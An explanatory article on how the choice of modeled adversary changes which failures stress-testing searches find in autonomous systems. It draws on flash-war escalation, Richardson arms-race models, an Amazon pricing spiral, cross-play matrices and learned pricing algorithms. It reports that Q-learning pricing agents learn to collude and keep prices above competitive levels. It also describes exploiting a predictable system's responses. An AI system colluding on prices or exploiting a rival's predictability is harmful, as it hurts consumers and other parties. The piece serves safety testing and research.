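# How the Choice of Modeled Opponent Changes the Failures Found in Tests of Autonomous Systems

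## Failure searches and the opponent inside them

A failure search is an automated search of computer simulations for sequences of events that end in a failure. Engineers run these searches on systems that act over many time steps, such as aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars. Failures in these systems are rare and usually require several unlucky events in a particular order. A military can use the same method to test an autonomous weapon before fielding it. But the weapon will face an adversary's system that the testers don't have. They must assume how that system will behave, and the failures they find depend partly on that assumption.

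A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The *system under test* is the autonomous system whose failures testers are looking for, and its policy stays fixed during a search. A *simulator* is a program that moves this system and its surroundings forward one time step at a time. A *failure event* occurs when a simulation enters a state that testers have declared a failure. The *opponent model* is the policy, or set of policies, that testers assume for the adversary's system. In a *runaway sequence*, each side's response provokes a stronger one from the other until the exchange passes a failure level. For example, one drone locks its radar onto another, the second closes in, the first fires a warning, and the second fires back.

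### Flash wars and the missing adversary

A flash war is a runaway escalation between two sides' autonomous weapons that moves too fast for people to stop. In an interview with the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the defense analyst Paul Scharre asked whether interactions could become so fast that they escalate in ways humans struggle to control.

The name comes from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, retells the regulators' account. By that account, an automated sell order completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and its interaction with high-frequency trading programs drove prices down. Other researchers have disputed this, and US prosecutors later charged a London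 trader with manipulating the market. The competing analyses seem to agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

Markets now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) points out that battlefields have no equivalent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* observes that a circuit breaker also needs somebody in charge of it, which in markets is the exchange, not individual traders. These are arguments by analogy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same parallel and presents automated missile retaliation as imaginable, which seems about as strong as the claim should be.

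The market case also explains why testers can't put the adversary's system on a test range. Scharre notes that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. A rival who can predict an autonomous system can exploit it, which he calls "behavioral hacking." A military that lent its system to the other side's testers would give them the knowledge needed to beat it.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

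Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the *most likely* way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that the search has to consider likelihood because, in many settings, it can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any driving software to avoid a crash. A search that returned only crashes like that would be of little use to a designer.

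The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a chain of decisions. At each step, a decision-maker sees a state, picks an action and collects a reward. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, possibly with some randomness. In AST, the decision-maker is the search, and the system under test is part of the world that the search acts on.

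The state, s, contains everything about the system under test, including its internal memory, and about its surroundings. The search's action is a *disturbance*, x, which sets whatever the simulator would otherwise leave to chance, such as gusts of wind, errors in a sensor reading, or the movements of other vehicles and people. Testers use expert knowledge or data to build a probability model, p(x | s), which gives the probability density of each disturbance in each state. At every time step, the system under test observes its surroundings and acts by its own policy, the search picks a disturbance, and the simulator uses both the action and the disturbance to compute the next state.

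The reward has three parts:

- While the simulation is still running, the search collects log p(x | s) for the disturbance it has just picked, so an unlikely disturbance costs it more than a likely one.
- If the simulation ends in a failure, the search collects a fixed bonus, R_E.
- If the simulation ends without a failure, the search pays a penalty d, the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing.

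AST takes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability because reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error algorithms it uses, maximizes a *sum* of rewards, while the probability of a whole path is a *product*. Suppose a path needs three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The path has probability 0.01, and the three natural logarithms add up to −4.6, which is the logarithm of 0.01. So the path with the highest sum of logarithms is also the most probable.

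The gap between the bonus and the penalty must be large enough that reaching a failure counts for more than following a likely path. The search then looks for a failure first and, after finding one, works only on making the path to it more probable. It doesn't distinguish severe failures from slight ones. The miss distance mainly speeds up the search by separating near misses from uneventful runs.

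The search is meant to find the most likely failure path, which is the sequence with the highest product of the p(x | s) terms among all sequences of disturbances that end in failure. That path is the most likely only under the model p that the testers supplied. If p assigns the wrong probabilities to another agent's behavior, the search will optimize for those wrong probabilities.

Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, but the search could work without it because it only needed to choose and replay the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, drawn from a statistical model of US airspace learned from a large body of radar data. In 18 of them, the search found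 a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In the other 82, either no path from the starting position led to a near mid-air collision, or the search failed to find one.

In one of the 18, the two aircraft crossed in altitude just after the first warning, before the pilots had begun to respond. One pilot then started to climb from below the other aircraft, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. The path had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the airspace model, which Lee and colleagues treat as an unnormalized measure of how likely the encounter is. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, object that such densities mean little in either absolute or relative terms, and that a reader could easily mistake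 them for proof of very low risk. They have a point, because the density belongs to one exact path and leaves out the countless slightly different paths that end in the same collision. They add that the failures AST returns tend to be minor variations on one another, because the search converges on a single peak. They instead resample around the failures found and reweight the samples to estimate the probability of the whole group.

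### Three places for the opponent

The adversary in a failure search can be a fixed policy inside the simulator, a random element whose moves the search chooses subject to a penalty, or the searching agent itself. Published tests involving aircraft, pedestrians and cars include examples of each, and the choice of adversary changes which failures a search can find.

The simulated pilots in the ACAS X test partly follow a fixed policy, which the search can't change. They obey the system's first instruction perfectly after five seconds, and later ones after three. The search can find failures that come from these delays, such as the altitude crossing above, but not failures that begin with a pilot ignoring an instruction, because the simulator contains no such pilot.

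The restriction is more serious for a weapon. Suppose the testers assume an opponent that backs off after a warning shot. However long the search varies the weather, sensor noise and starting positions, it will never produce an opponent that responds with a salvo. But if the assumed policy is right and the rest of the simulator is accurate, the failures it finds will be accurate too. Testers who managed to obtain the adversary's software could use it as the assumed policy without understanding how it works.

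The same pilots are **a random element** when no instruction is in force. Their commands then follow the statistical airspace model, and the search picks among them. In a simpler case, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues tested a driving model as it approached a crosswalk (*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. The pedestrian model was a bell curve centered on zero acceleration, so the average pedestrian keeps a steady speed and direction, and the search's penalty grew the further it pushed a pedestrian from that average.

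The search found collisions in all three set-ups that Koren and colleagues tried. In two of them, the pedestrian was to blame for in effect walking into the car, and they concede that those cases give a designer nothing to fix. The other exposed a defect in the driving model, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the curb.

With the opponent in this position, the search can find behavior that the testers never wrote down, as long as the model gives it some probability. The weakness is in the model. Koren and colleagues give their pedestrians the same average behavior wherever the car is, and acknowledge that real pedestrians might not behave this way. That may be acceptable in a crosswalk test, but in a test for escalation the testers are looking for runaway sequences of responses, and an opponent whose probabilities don't depend on the system's actions can retaliate only by coincidence.

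AST allows p to depend on the state, so testers can model a reactive opponent. But it assumes that, given the state, disturbances are independent from one time step to the next. If a hostile maneuver needs five steps and the model gives each step a probability of 0.01, the whole maneuver has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and the search will rank almost any other failure above it. An adversary that has programmed the maneuver, however, will carry out all five steps. If there is a 1 percent chance that it has done so, the true probability is about 0.01, and the model's estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred million. Testers can fix this by making the opponent's plan part of the state, but they then need a probability for the plan, which they can't get from radar archives.

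Some failure searches look for the opponent's whole policy. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) use reinforcement learning to train adversaries that make a system break its specification. Their example is a Pac-Man-style chase on a grid. A pursuer that could jump to any square would win at once and make the test worthless, so they limit it to one square per time step in each direction. They write both the specification and such limits in a formal logic, and the training rewards follow automatically from it.

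The grid also shows why a policy is more useful than a recorded sequence of moves. From one starting position, three steps up and two to the left trap the evader in the top left corner. If the evader starts in that corner and the pursuer in the bottom right, the same five moves fail. A pursuer with a policy adjusts its moves to the evader's position.

A searching opponent can find failures that require deliberate, patient provocation, which the other two placements tend to hide. In principle it can do anything its limits allow, so its realism depends entirely on those limits. Lipkis and Agogino note that testers often set them with a handpicked rule of thumb. In practice the limits are the opponent model, though less obviously so. Tests with a fixed opponent are more likely to miss failures that the real adversary would trigger, while tests with a loosely limited searching opponent are more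 likely to produce failures that no real adversary would trigger.

A random element and a searching agent differ less than the labels suggest, because AST also steers its pedestrians toward a crash. Koren and colleagues let their pedestrian do nearly anything but penalize strange behavior, while Qin and colleagues require their pursuer to stay within set rules, with no penalty for strangeness.

### Some game theory

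When the opponent chooses its own policy, game theory provides the natural terms, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce them. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is paper. Training an adversary against a fixed system under test is an attempt to compute a best response to that system, although reinforcement learning may not find it.

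In a *mixed strategy*, a player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Against a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper is still the best response and wins 0.25 points a round on average. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time, and any reply to that mixture averages zero points.

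Rock-paper-scissors is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a *general-sum* game, gains and losses needn't cancel, and both players can end up worse off. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if neither does. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law uses this example to explain why a military system built to win engagements might escalate them into a wider conflict that its owners never wanted.

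Escalation between armed states is a general-sum game, since both sides can lose a war. If testers reward an adversary only for making the system under test fail, it plays a zero-sum game and will accept any damage to its own side unless the testers include that damage in its reward or limits.

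## Why a failure belongs to a pair of policies

When two autonomous systems respond to each other, both policies determine whether the exchange keeps escalating. A model with one number per side can show this. The *level* of an exchange is the strength of the latest action by the system under test. In each round, the opponent responds to that action, and the system then responds with an action 1.2 times as strong as the opponent's. The exchange starts at level 1, and testers count any level above 10 as a failure.

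Suppose the system could meet any one of three opponents, which respond with 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5 times the system's last action. Each round multiplies the level by the product of the two sides' multipliers.

| Opponent's multiplier | Change in level per round | Level after 20 rounds | First round above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 0.84 | 0.03 | never |
| 0.9 | × 1.08 | 4.66 | 30 |
| 1.5 | × 1.8 | about 127,000 | 4 |

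The system is identical in all three rows, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is safe without specifying the opponent. Failure also depends on the system's own policy. If the system answered with 0.6 times the opponent's action, the exchange with the 1.5 opponent would shrink by a tenth each round.

The *failure set* of a system is the set of all opponent policies it fails against. This system's failure set includes every opponent that answers with a fixed multiple above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If designers raised the system's own multiplier to 1.5, perhaps to prepare it for a tough opponent, the 0.7 opponent would join the failure set, since 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05.

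The length of the simulation also affects whether testers find a failure. Testers who guessed the 0.9 opponent's policy exactly but stopped after 20 rounds would see the level reach 4.66 and record no failure. Within 20 rounds, only opponents with multipliers above about 0.935 push the level past 10. The testers could catch the slow runaway by checking whether the level was still rising when the simulation ended.

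### Missed and invented failures

A *missed failure* occurs against the real opponent but not against the modeled one. An *invented failure* occurs against the modeled opponent but not against any opponent the system could meet. The table gives an example of each, assuming the simulations run long enough.

| | Fails against the real opponent | Doesn't fail against the real opponent |
|---|---|---|
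| Fails against the modeled opponent | Failure found (modeled 1.5, real 0.9) | Invented failure, or a weakness that another opponent could trigger (modeled 1.5, real 0.7) |
| Doesn't fail against the modeled opponent | Missed failure (modeled 0.7, real 1.5) | No failure (modeled 0.7, real 0.8) |

In the top right cell, a failure found against a 1.5 opponent won't happen today if the current adversary answers with 0.7. But it is an invented failure only if no adversary could ever answer with 1.5, for instance because no launcher can fire that fast. Otherwise the testers have found a real weakness that the current adversary doesn't trigger.

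Even the top left cell can be misleading. Testers who modeled the opponent at 1.5 would conclude that operators have four rounds to step in, but they have thirty against the real 0.9 opponent.

Testers who lack the adversary's system can't tell which column they are in. Testers of self-driving cars can get closer to an answer by repeating a simulated test on a track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They then ran seven of the simulated cases with a real car and a pedestrian dummy at a test site in California. Of the 23 track runs, 5 were unsafe both in simulation and on the track, 3 were unsafe only in simulation, 1 was unsafe only on the track, and 14 were safe in both.

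They had programmed the dummy to follow the simulated pedestrian's path, so the four mismatches came from the simulator, the equipment and the car's software, not from a changed opponent. Testers can therefore expect some errors of both kinds even with a perfect opponent model. One case that was unsafe in simulation was unsafe twice and safe twice on the track. When a system behaves differently from run to run, each cell of the table holds a probability.

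For small machines, researchers can compute something close to the whole failure set. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) model a machine's surroundings as a list of states and the permitted steps between them. They then add steps that the model left out, such as a nurse pressing the wrong key, and check whether the machine stays safe. They define robustness as the collection of all sets of extra steps that leave the machine safe. They list only the largest of these sets, because a machine that is safe with one set of extra steps is also safe with any part of that set.

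Meira-Góes and colleagues applied this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw gave patients overdoses, some of them fatal. The Therac-25 and a related machine, the Therac-20, are both safe if the nurse follows the expected routine, so a test with only that nurse would have missed the difference between them. But the Therac-20 tolerates every departure from the routine that the Therac-25 does, and some that the Therac-25 does not. Comparing the two exposed the bug in the Therac-25, and after the researchers fixed it in the model, the two machines were equally robust.

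The opposite error is to count a failure that depends on a physically impossible step. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) use the same definition of robustness and point out that most of the extra steps it allows are physically impossible. A factory cell with one machine and a one-slot buffer already has 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of extra steps, including some in which the machine releases a part it never received.

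Shih and colleagues asked a large language model, GPT-5.2, which extra steps could really happen, and it listed 18. An exhaustive check then showed that the cell's controller stays safe under 15 of them together, but fails, for example, if the buffer tries to unload a part and the part stays put, because the controller then lets in another part and the buffer overflows. The check covers only the listed steps, so it may miss a failure if the language model leaves out a step that can happen.

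### Driven and self-sustaining failures

The 0.7 opponent can also end up in a failure if something outside the exchange keeps adding to the level. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 2 to the system's action in every round. Each level is then 0.84 times the previous one, plus 2. Starting from 1, the level passes 10 in round 9 and keeps climbing toward a limit of 2/(1 − 0.84), or 12.5. If the fault stops after round 9, the level drops from 10.1 to 8.5 in the next round and keeps falling.

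This is a *driven* failure, which lasts only as long as the outside push does. A better sensor prevents it, since a push of 1.6 or less can never take this pair past 10. The runaway against the 0.9 opponent is *self-sustaining*, because the two policies keep it growing without an outside push. A better sensor wouldn't fix that failure, which requires a change to the system's own responses.

A failure search can confuse the two. Adaptive stress testing picks a disturbance at every time step, so it can apply a steady push of this sort. Testers can tell the difference by replaying the sequence, removing the disturbances partway through, and checking whether the level falls.

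Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in World War I, worked out the general condition for a self-sustaining runaway. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites his work as an example of how feedback loops can lead to military conflict. His equations describe the arms levels x and y of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

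dy/dt = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The numbers a and b measure how much the cost and fatigue of its own arms restrain each country. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which push arms up (or down, if negative) whatever the other side does.

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, derives the condition. The two arms levels have a balance point at which neither changes. Distances from that point grow or shrink over time as combinations of terms of the form e^(λt), where λ solves

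λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

Both solutions are real. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab > kl, both solutions are negative and the arms levels return to the balance point. If ab < kl, one solution is positive and the levels move away from the balance point, which produces an arms race if they start high enough.

Dividing by ab turns the stability condition into (k/a) × (l/b) < 1. Leaving grievances aside, k/a is the level of arms one country would settle at for each unit its rival holds. So the condition is the same as in the example, where 1.2 times the opponent's multiplier must stay below 1. The grievances g and h aren't part of the condition, so they can't make a stable pair unstable, though they do move the balance point, as the faulty sensor did. Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness (k or l) for aggressive intent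 (g or h).

He also tried a version in which each country reacts to the *difference* between the rival's arms and its own. With K and L as the strengths of these reactions, the condition becomes (a + K)(b + L) > KL, which always holds. He judged this version inadequate because arms races do occur. If testers built both sides of a simulation this way, they could not find a self-sustaining runaway, whatever numbers they used.

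Richardson checked his equations against the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Assuming that the two alliances had the same coefficients, he estimated that k exceeded a by about 0.73 per year, which puts the pair well into the unstable range. However, he had only four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that exponential growth can also come from inside each country, for example from its arms industry, or from both countries responding to a third.

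AI agents could create the same confusion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a seller whose small price cut leads a large population of shopping agents to switch at once, each responding to the price cut and not to the other agents. If the seller then reacts, and its reaction becomes a new signal for all of them, a feedback loop forms. The 2010 stock market crash probably involved both an outside push and a feedback loop, if trading algorithms worsened it without causing it, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports. Whether a failure needs an outside push is one of the easier questions for testers to settle, because they can rerun a simulation without the push, while historians can't rerun 1909 without the arms industry.

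### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011, the price of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen had been following the prices of the only two sellers with new copies, profnath and bordeebook. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, profnath once a day set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

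The product of the two multipliers is about 1.2684, so prices rose by roughly 27 percent a round. The published prices are consistent with these multipliers, since eight rounds starting from $3,536,675.57, one of bordeebook's earlier prices, end within $50 of the peak. Rounding in the multipliers can account for the difference.

Each rule makes some sense by itself. A seller who has the book may want to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have a copy and planned to buy one from its rival if an order came in, which would require a markup. Against a rival that undercut it by 25 percent, bordeebook's rule would have made prices fall by about 5 percent a round. Neither program would have shown a problem in a test against sellers with fixed prices.

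On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Anderson (2011) reported in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the price was back up to $237.19 four days later. The old multipliers wouldn't produce exactly that figure, so one of the sellers may have changed a setting, but lowering the prices hadn't stopped them from climbing again.

### Caps, thresholds, delays and learning

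Eisen notes that the booksellers' programs had no "sanity check" on prices. A check that caps an opponent's actions can take that opponent out of the failure set even when the product of the multipliers is above 1. Suppose the 1.5 opponent's actions are capped at 8. The level then climbs to 1.2 × 8, or 9.6, and stays there. If the real opponent's cap is 9, the level passes 10 in round 4, so a test that sets the cap one unit too low misses the failure. Even with a cap of 8, an outside push can still cause a failure, since the faulty sensor would lift the level to 11.6.

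If a policy has a threshold, the failure depends on where the exchange starts. An opponent that ignores everything below level 2, and answers anything else with 1.5 times the system's action, does nothing if the exchange starts at 1. If a single disturbance raises the level to 2, the two policies sustain the escalation without another disturbance, and the level passes 10 three rounds later.

A threshold in the system under test can prevent failures against aggressive opponents but not against milder ones. Suppose designers add a safeguard that hands control to a human whenever the opponent's action is more than 1.5 times its previous one. Against the 1.5 opponent, whose actions grow 1.8-fold each round, the safeguard triggers in round 2. The 0.9 opponent's actions grow by only 8 percent a round, so the safeguard never triggers and the level still passes 10 in round 30. The failure set now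 runs from multipliers of about 0.83 to 1.25, so testers who tried only the most aggressive opponent would declare the system safe.

**Delays** can hide a runaway or create one. If each exchange with the 1.5 opponent took six rounds instead of one, the level would pass 10 only in round 24, and a 20-round simulation would miss it. The more surprising effect is in Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*. They study Richardson's equations when both countries react with a delay τ, and prove that even if ab > kl, the balance point is stable only while

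τ < π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)].

With a and b at 1 per year and k and l at 0.5, the pair becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 1.05 years, even though the product (k/a) × (l/b) is 0.25, which looks safe. Beyond that limit, arms levels swing around the balance point by growing amounts. An earlier analysis had put the limit three times too high.

In the model, each country also responds late to its *own* arms level, so it keeps building after it should have stopped. If only the reaction to the rival were late, ab > kl would be enough for stability however long the delay. To model delays, testers therefore need to know both what an opponent is slow to notice and how slow it is.

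A failure may also depend on more than two policies. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. For example, if three systems each respond with 0.6 times the sum of the others' last actions, the actions of any two alone shrink toward zero. With all three acting at the same level, each responds with 1.2 times that level, so the actions grow by 20 percent a round. Testing a system against one opponent at a time would never reveal this instability.

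An opponent that learns is harder still, because its multiplier changes. Suppose an opponent's multiplier starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.1 every round. After three rounds the level is 0.87, lower than at the start, and the opponent looks harmless, but the level passes 10 in round 10. Within a single exchange, testers can treat this opponent as one policy with a memory and include it in the failure set. They can't do the same with an adversary that rewrites its software between exchanges, since the policy they tested no longer exists. The data on India and Pakistan show a similar change. Smith reports that their military spending from 1962 to 1997 gave some support to a stable relationship of Richardson's type, which then seemed to break down around the time both countries went nuclear.

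A learning opponent may also discover how the system responds. Eisen and the people he talked to soon started thinking of ways to exploit prices they could predict to five significant digits. An opponent that has worked out the system's multiplier of 1.2 doesn't need a runaway, because a single action of 8.4 gets a reply of 10.08.

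## Whether a failure found against one opponent appears against others

When a search finds a failure against a modeled opponent, testers need to know how much the failure depends on that opponent. They can replay the opponent's recorded actions, rerun the same starting conditions with a new opponent, or repeat the whole search against the new one. Researchers loosely call all of these "transfer", but a failure can appear in one of these tests and not in the others.

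### Replay, rerun and repeated search

In a *replay*, the simulator repeats the opponent's recorded actions at each step, whatever the system does. If nothing is random and the system, simulator and disturbances are unchanged, the same failure must occur, so engineers can confirm it and study it repeatedly. A replay can't show how a second opponent would behave, because it uses only the recorded opponent's actions. At most, testers can feed each recorded situation to the second opponent's policy and note the first step at which its action differs from the recording. If it never differs, the second opponent would cause the same failure.

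Replay misleads once the system behaves differently than it did in the recording, for example because engineers have modified it. Suppose that after the earlier runaway between the 1.2 system and the 1.5 opponent, engineers cut the system's multiplier to 0.6. Against a live opponent, the exchange now dies down. But the recorded actions are 1.5, 2.7, 4.9, 8.7, 15.7 and 28.3, and they keep growing even though the system now responds less strongly. In the replay, the level passes 10 in round 6, so the repaired system appears to fail.

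A replay can just as easily miss a failure that would occur against a live opponent. Suppose engineers raise the system's multiplier to 1.5 and replay a recording of the 0.7 opponent in which its actions shrink by 16 percent a round. The level falls during the replay, but against a live 0.7 opponent it would keep growing and pass 10 in round 48.

Developers of self-driving cars know the first error well, because they often test in "log replay," where the surrounding vehicles repeat movements recorded on real roads. *CaRL* (2025), which trains driving software by reinforcement learning, notes that a car can get into a collision in such a test just by standing still. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that log replay produced many collisions when the tested car's behavior differed from the log, and that learned models of the surrounding traffic produced far fewer. However, the learned models that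 imitate recorded driving also produced markedly more collisions when the tested car departed from the log.

Testers keep using replay because it takes little compute. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an AI model to control the people and vehicles around the tested car. For collision tests, it records their movements once and replays them for every driving program. For tests of decisions such as honking, the model controls them during the test, since a recorded pedestrian can't respond to a horn.

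A *rerun* starts from the same positions, speeds and weather but uses a different simulated opponent and lets it react. If the system fails again, the failure doesn't depend on the first opponent alone. If it doesn't fail, the testers have learned only that this start is safe with the new one.

Testers also have to decide whether to reuse the recorded disturbances. The search may have timed a sensor error for step 12, when the system was most exposed. Against a new opponent, the system may be most exposed at step 15, so an error at step 12 does no harm. Reusing the old disturbances can therefore make a failure look more specific to the first opponent than it is. Testers can instead run many tests from each starting point with new disturbances, but they may then miss failures that occur only with a rare disturbance.

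A *repeated search* can use new starts and disturbances against the new opponent. It is the only one of these tests designed to find failures the first opponent never triggered, and it takes about as much effort as the original search. The new failures may have little in common with the old ones, so testers must still compare the sequences to judge whether both opponents exposed the same weakness. If the repeated search finds nothing, the system may be safe against that opponent, or the search may have missed failures.

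### Cross-play matrices

*Cross-play* means running a policy against opponents other than those it was trained or searched with. A *cross-play matrix* tabulates the results, with policies in rows and opponents in columns. For a failure search, each row can instead represent the opponent used in the search, and each column the opponent used in the rerun. Each cell then gives the share of failures found against the row's opponent that recur against the column's opponent.

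Suppose the 1.2 system faces three of the earlier opponents: a *mild* one with a multiplier of 0.9, an *aggressive* one with 1.5, and a *threshold* one that also uses 1.5 but ignores everything below level 2. Simulations last 20 rounds, and the search can choose only a starting level between 1 and 3. The mild opponent causes a failure from starting levels above about 2.15, the threshold opponent from 2 upward, and the aggressive opponent from every level in the range. If each search returns failures spread evenly over the starts that fail, the matrix looks like this:

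| Searched against | Recur against mild | Recur against aggressive | Recur against threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 43% | 100% | 50% |
| Threshold | 85% | 100% | 100% |

In the matrix, every failure found against the mild opponent recurs against the aggressive one, but fewer than half of those found against the aggressive opponent recur against the mild one. Testers who searched only against the aggressive opponent would find the most failures but overstate the danger from the mild one. Rerunning a known failure against another opponent can also miss failures that a new search would find. A failure that starts at 1.5 against the aggressive opponent disappears when testers substitute the mild one, but a repeated search would soon find that the mild opponent causes a failure starting at 2.2.

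### Laser tag with a stranger

Researchers who train several agents together use cross-play matrices to check whether the agents have learned to play a game in general or only with each other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, 2017) introduced an early version called *joint-policy correlation*. The researchers trained two agents at the same time in a simple grid world, with each agent treating the other as part of its surroundings. In their laser-tag game, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, and the agent that was hit moves to a new starting point.

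To build the matrix, they repeated the same training several times and changed only the seed of the random number generator. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2, including those from different runs, and averaged the two players' combined score over 100 episodes. The cells on the diagonal hold the scores of pairs that trained together. With D̄ as the average of those cells and Ō as the average of all the others, the proportional loss is

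R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄.

On the small laser-tag map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 on average and pairs that had not scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2 percent. On the largest map, the averages were 20.15 and 5.71, a loss of 71.7 percent. The loss grew as the maps got larger and each agent saw less of them. Training against a mixture of opponents, which a later section explains, cut the loss on the largest map to 15 percent. In a gathering game, where agents pick up apples and can't tag each other, the average fell only from 147.34 to 146.89, a loss of 0.3 percent. According to Lanctot and colleagues, this game presumably doesn't require coordination, so the two policies are independent.

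A runaway exchange seems more like laser tag than apple picking, since each side's action depends on what the other just did. But the percentages measure points, so they don't show how many failures a search would lose if testers changed the opponent. Changing the opponent may also have a smaller effect in a failure search, because only the opponent can adapt while the system's policy is fixed, whereas in laser tag both agents had adapted to each other.

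### Pricing algorithms that collude only with their training rivals

Economists have a version of the experiment in which two pricing algorithms learn by repeatedly setting prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms use Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how profitable each price will be in each situation. They tend to settle on prices well above the competitive level, an outcome that is harmful in itself and that the two policies produce together. If an experimenter forces one algorithm to cut its price, the other cuts too, and then both raise their prices back up. Many economists have interpreted this as a cartel that punishes defectors.

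Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, took algorithms from separate training runs, switched off learning, and set them against each other. They measured collusion with an index that is 0 when profits equal those in the single-round Nash equilibrium and 1 when the two firms earn the highest possible joint profit. The index was between 0.70 and 0.87 for algorithms that had trained together. Against an unfamiliar rival with the same costs, it fell to about zero. When the rival's costs also differed from those in training, it fell by an average of 72 percent under Lanctot and colleagues' formula.

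Eschenbaum and colleagues traced the collapse to how the algorithms respond when prices move away from their usual level. Two pairs can settle on the same high price but respond differently to a price cut. When an algorithm from one pair plays against an algorithm from the other, neither gets the sequence of responses that would lead it back to the high price.

A much larger test gave a similar result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs, then tested 2,000 random matchings of algorithms from different pairs, again with learning switched off. Their index, which uses prices instead of profits, fell 80 percent, from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell to 0.138 even when both algorithms came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Each algorithm looks up its next price in a table with 225 rows, one for each combination of the two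 latest prices. Late in training, a pair visits only a few of those rows. A new rival soon leads the algorithm into rows it hardly updated during training, where its choices are close to arbitrary.

A regulator who tested only the original pairs of algorithms would therefore find a harm that mostly disappears with other rivals. The harm can return if the algorithms keep learning. In earlier work cited by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues re-matched their algorithms and let them continue to learn. The extra profit from collusion fell from 85 percent of the maximum to about 20 percent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of further rounds. A cross-play test with frozen policies therefore can't rule out a failure that two systems would learn to produce during a long deployment.

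Simpler policies kept their behavior much better against new opponents. When Eschenbaum and colleagues based each algorithm's choices only on its own last price, and not its rival's, those that colluded in training colluded just as much with algorithms they hadn't trained with. The two booksellers on Amazon are a similar case, because bordeebook's fixed markup would have driven prices up with any rival that undercut it by less than about 21 percent. Failures caused by a simple rule will probably recur against many opponents, while those that depend on a finely tuned sequence of responses will recur against few. Nobody has tested this on runaway sequences between weapons.

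### Swapping the adversary

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment closer to a test of one fixed system. They trained simulated robots to walk while an adversary interfered by adding its own commands to the robot's. Each of the adversary's commands was limited to a quarter of the robot's maximum, and its reward was the negative of the robot's. After training, they paired each robot with adversaries from other training runs and averaged the robot's reward over 20 trials per pairing.

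Robots trained against one adversary scored well against it but very poorly against an adversary from any other training run. Robots trained against three adversaries generally maintained their performance against the three from another run. Testers who used only the training adversary would have missed the first group's failures.

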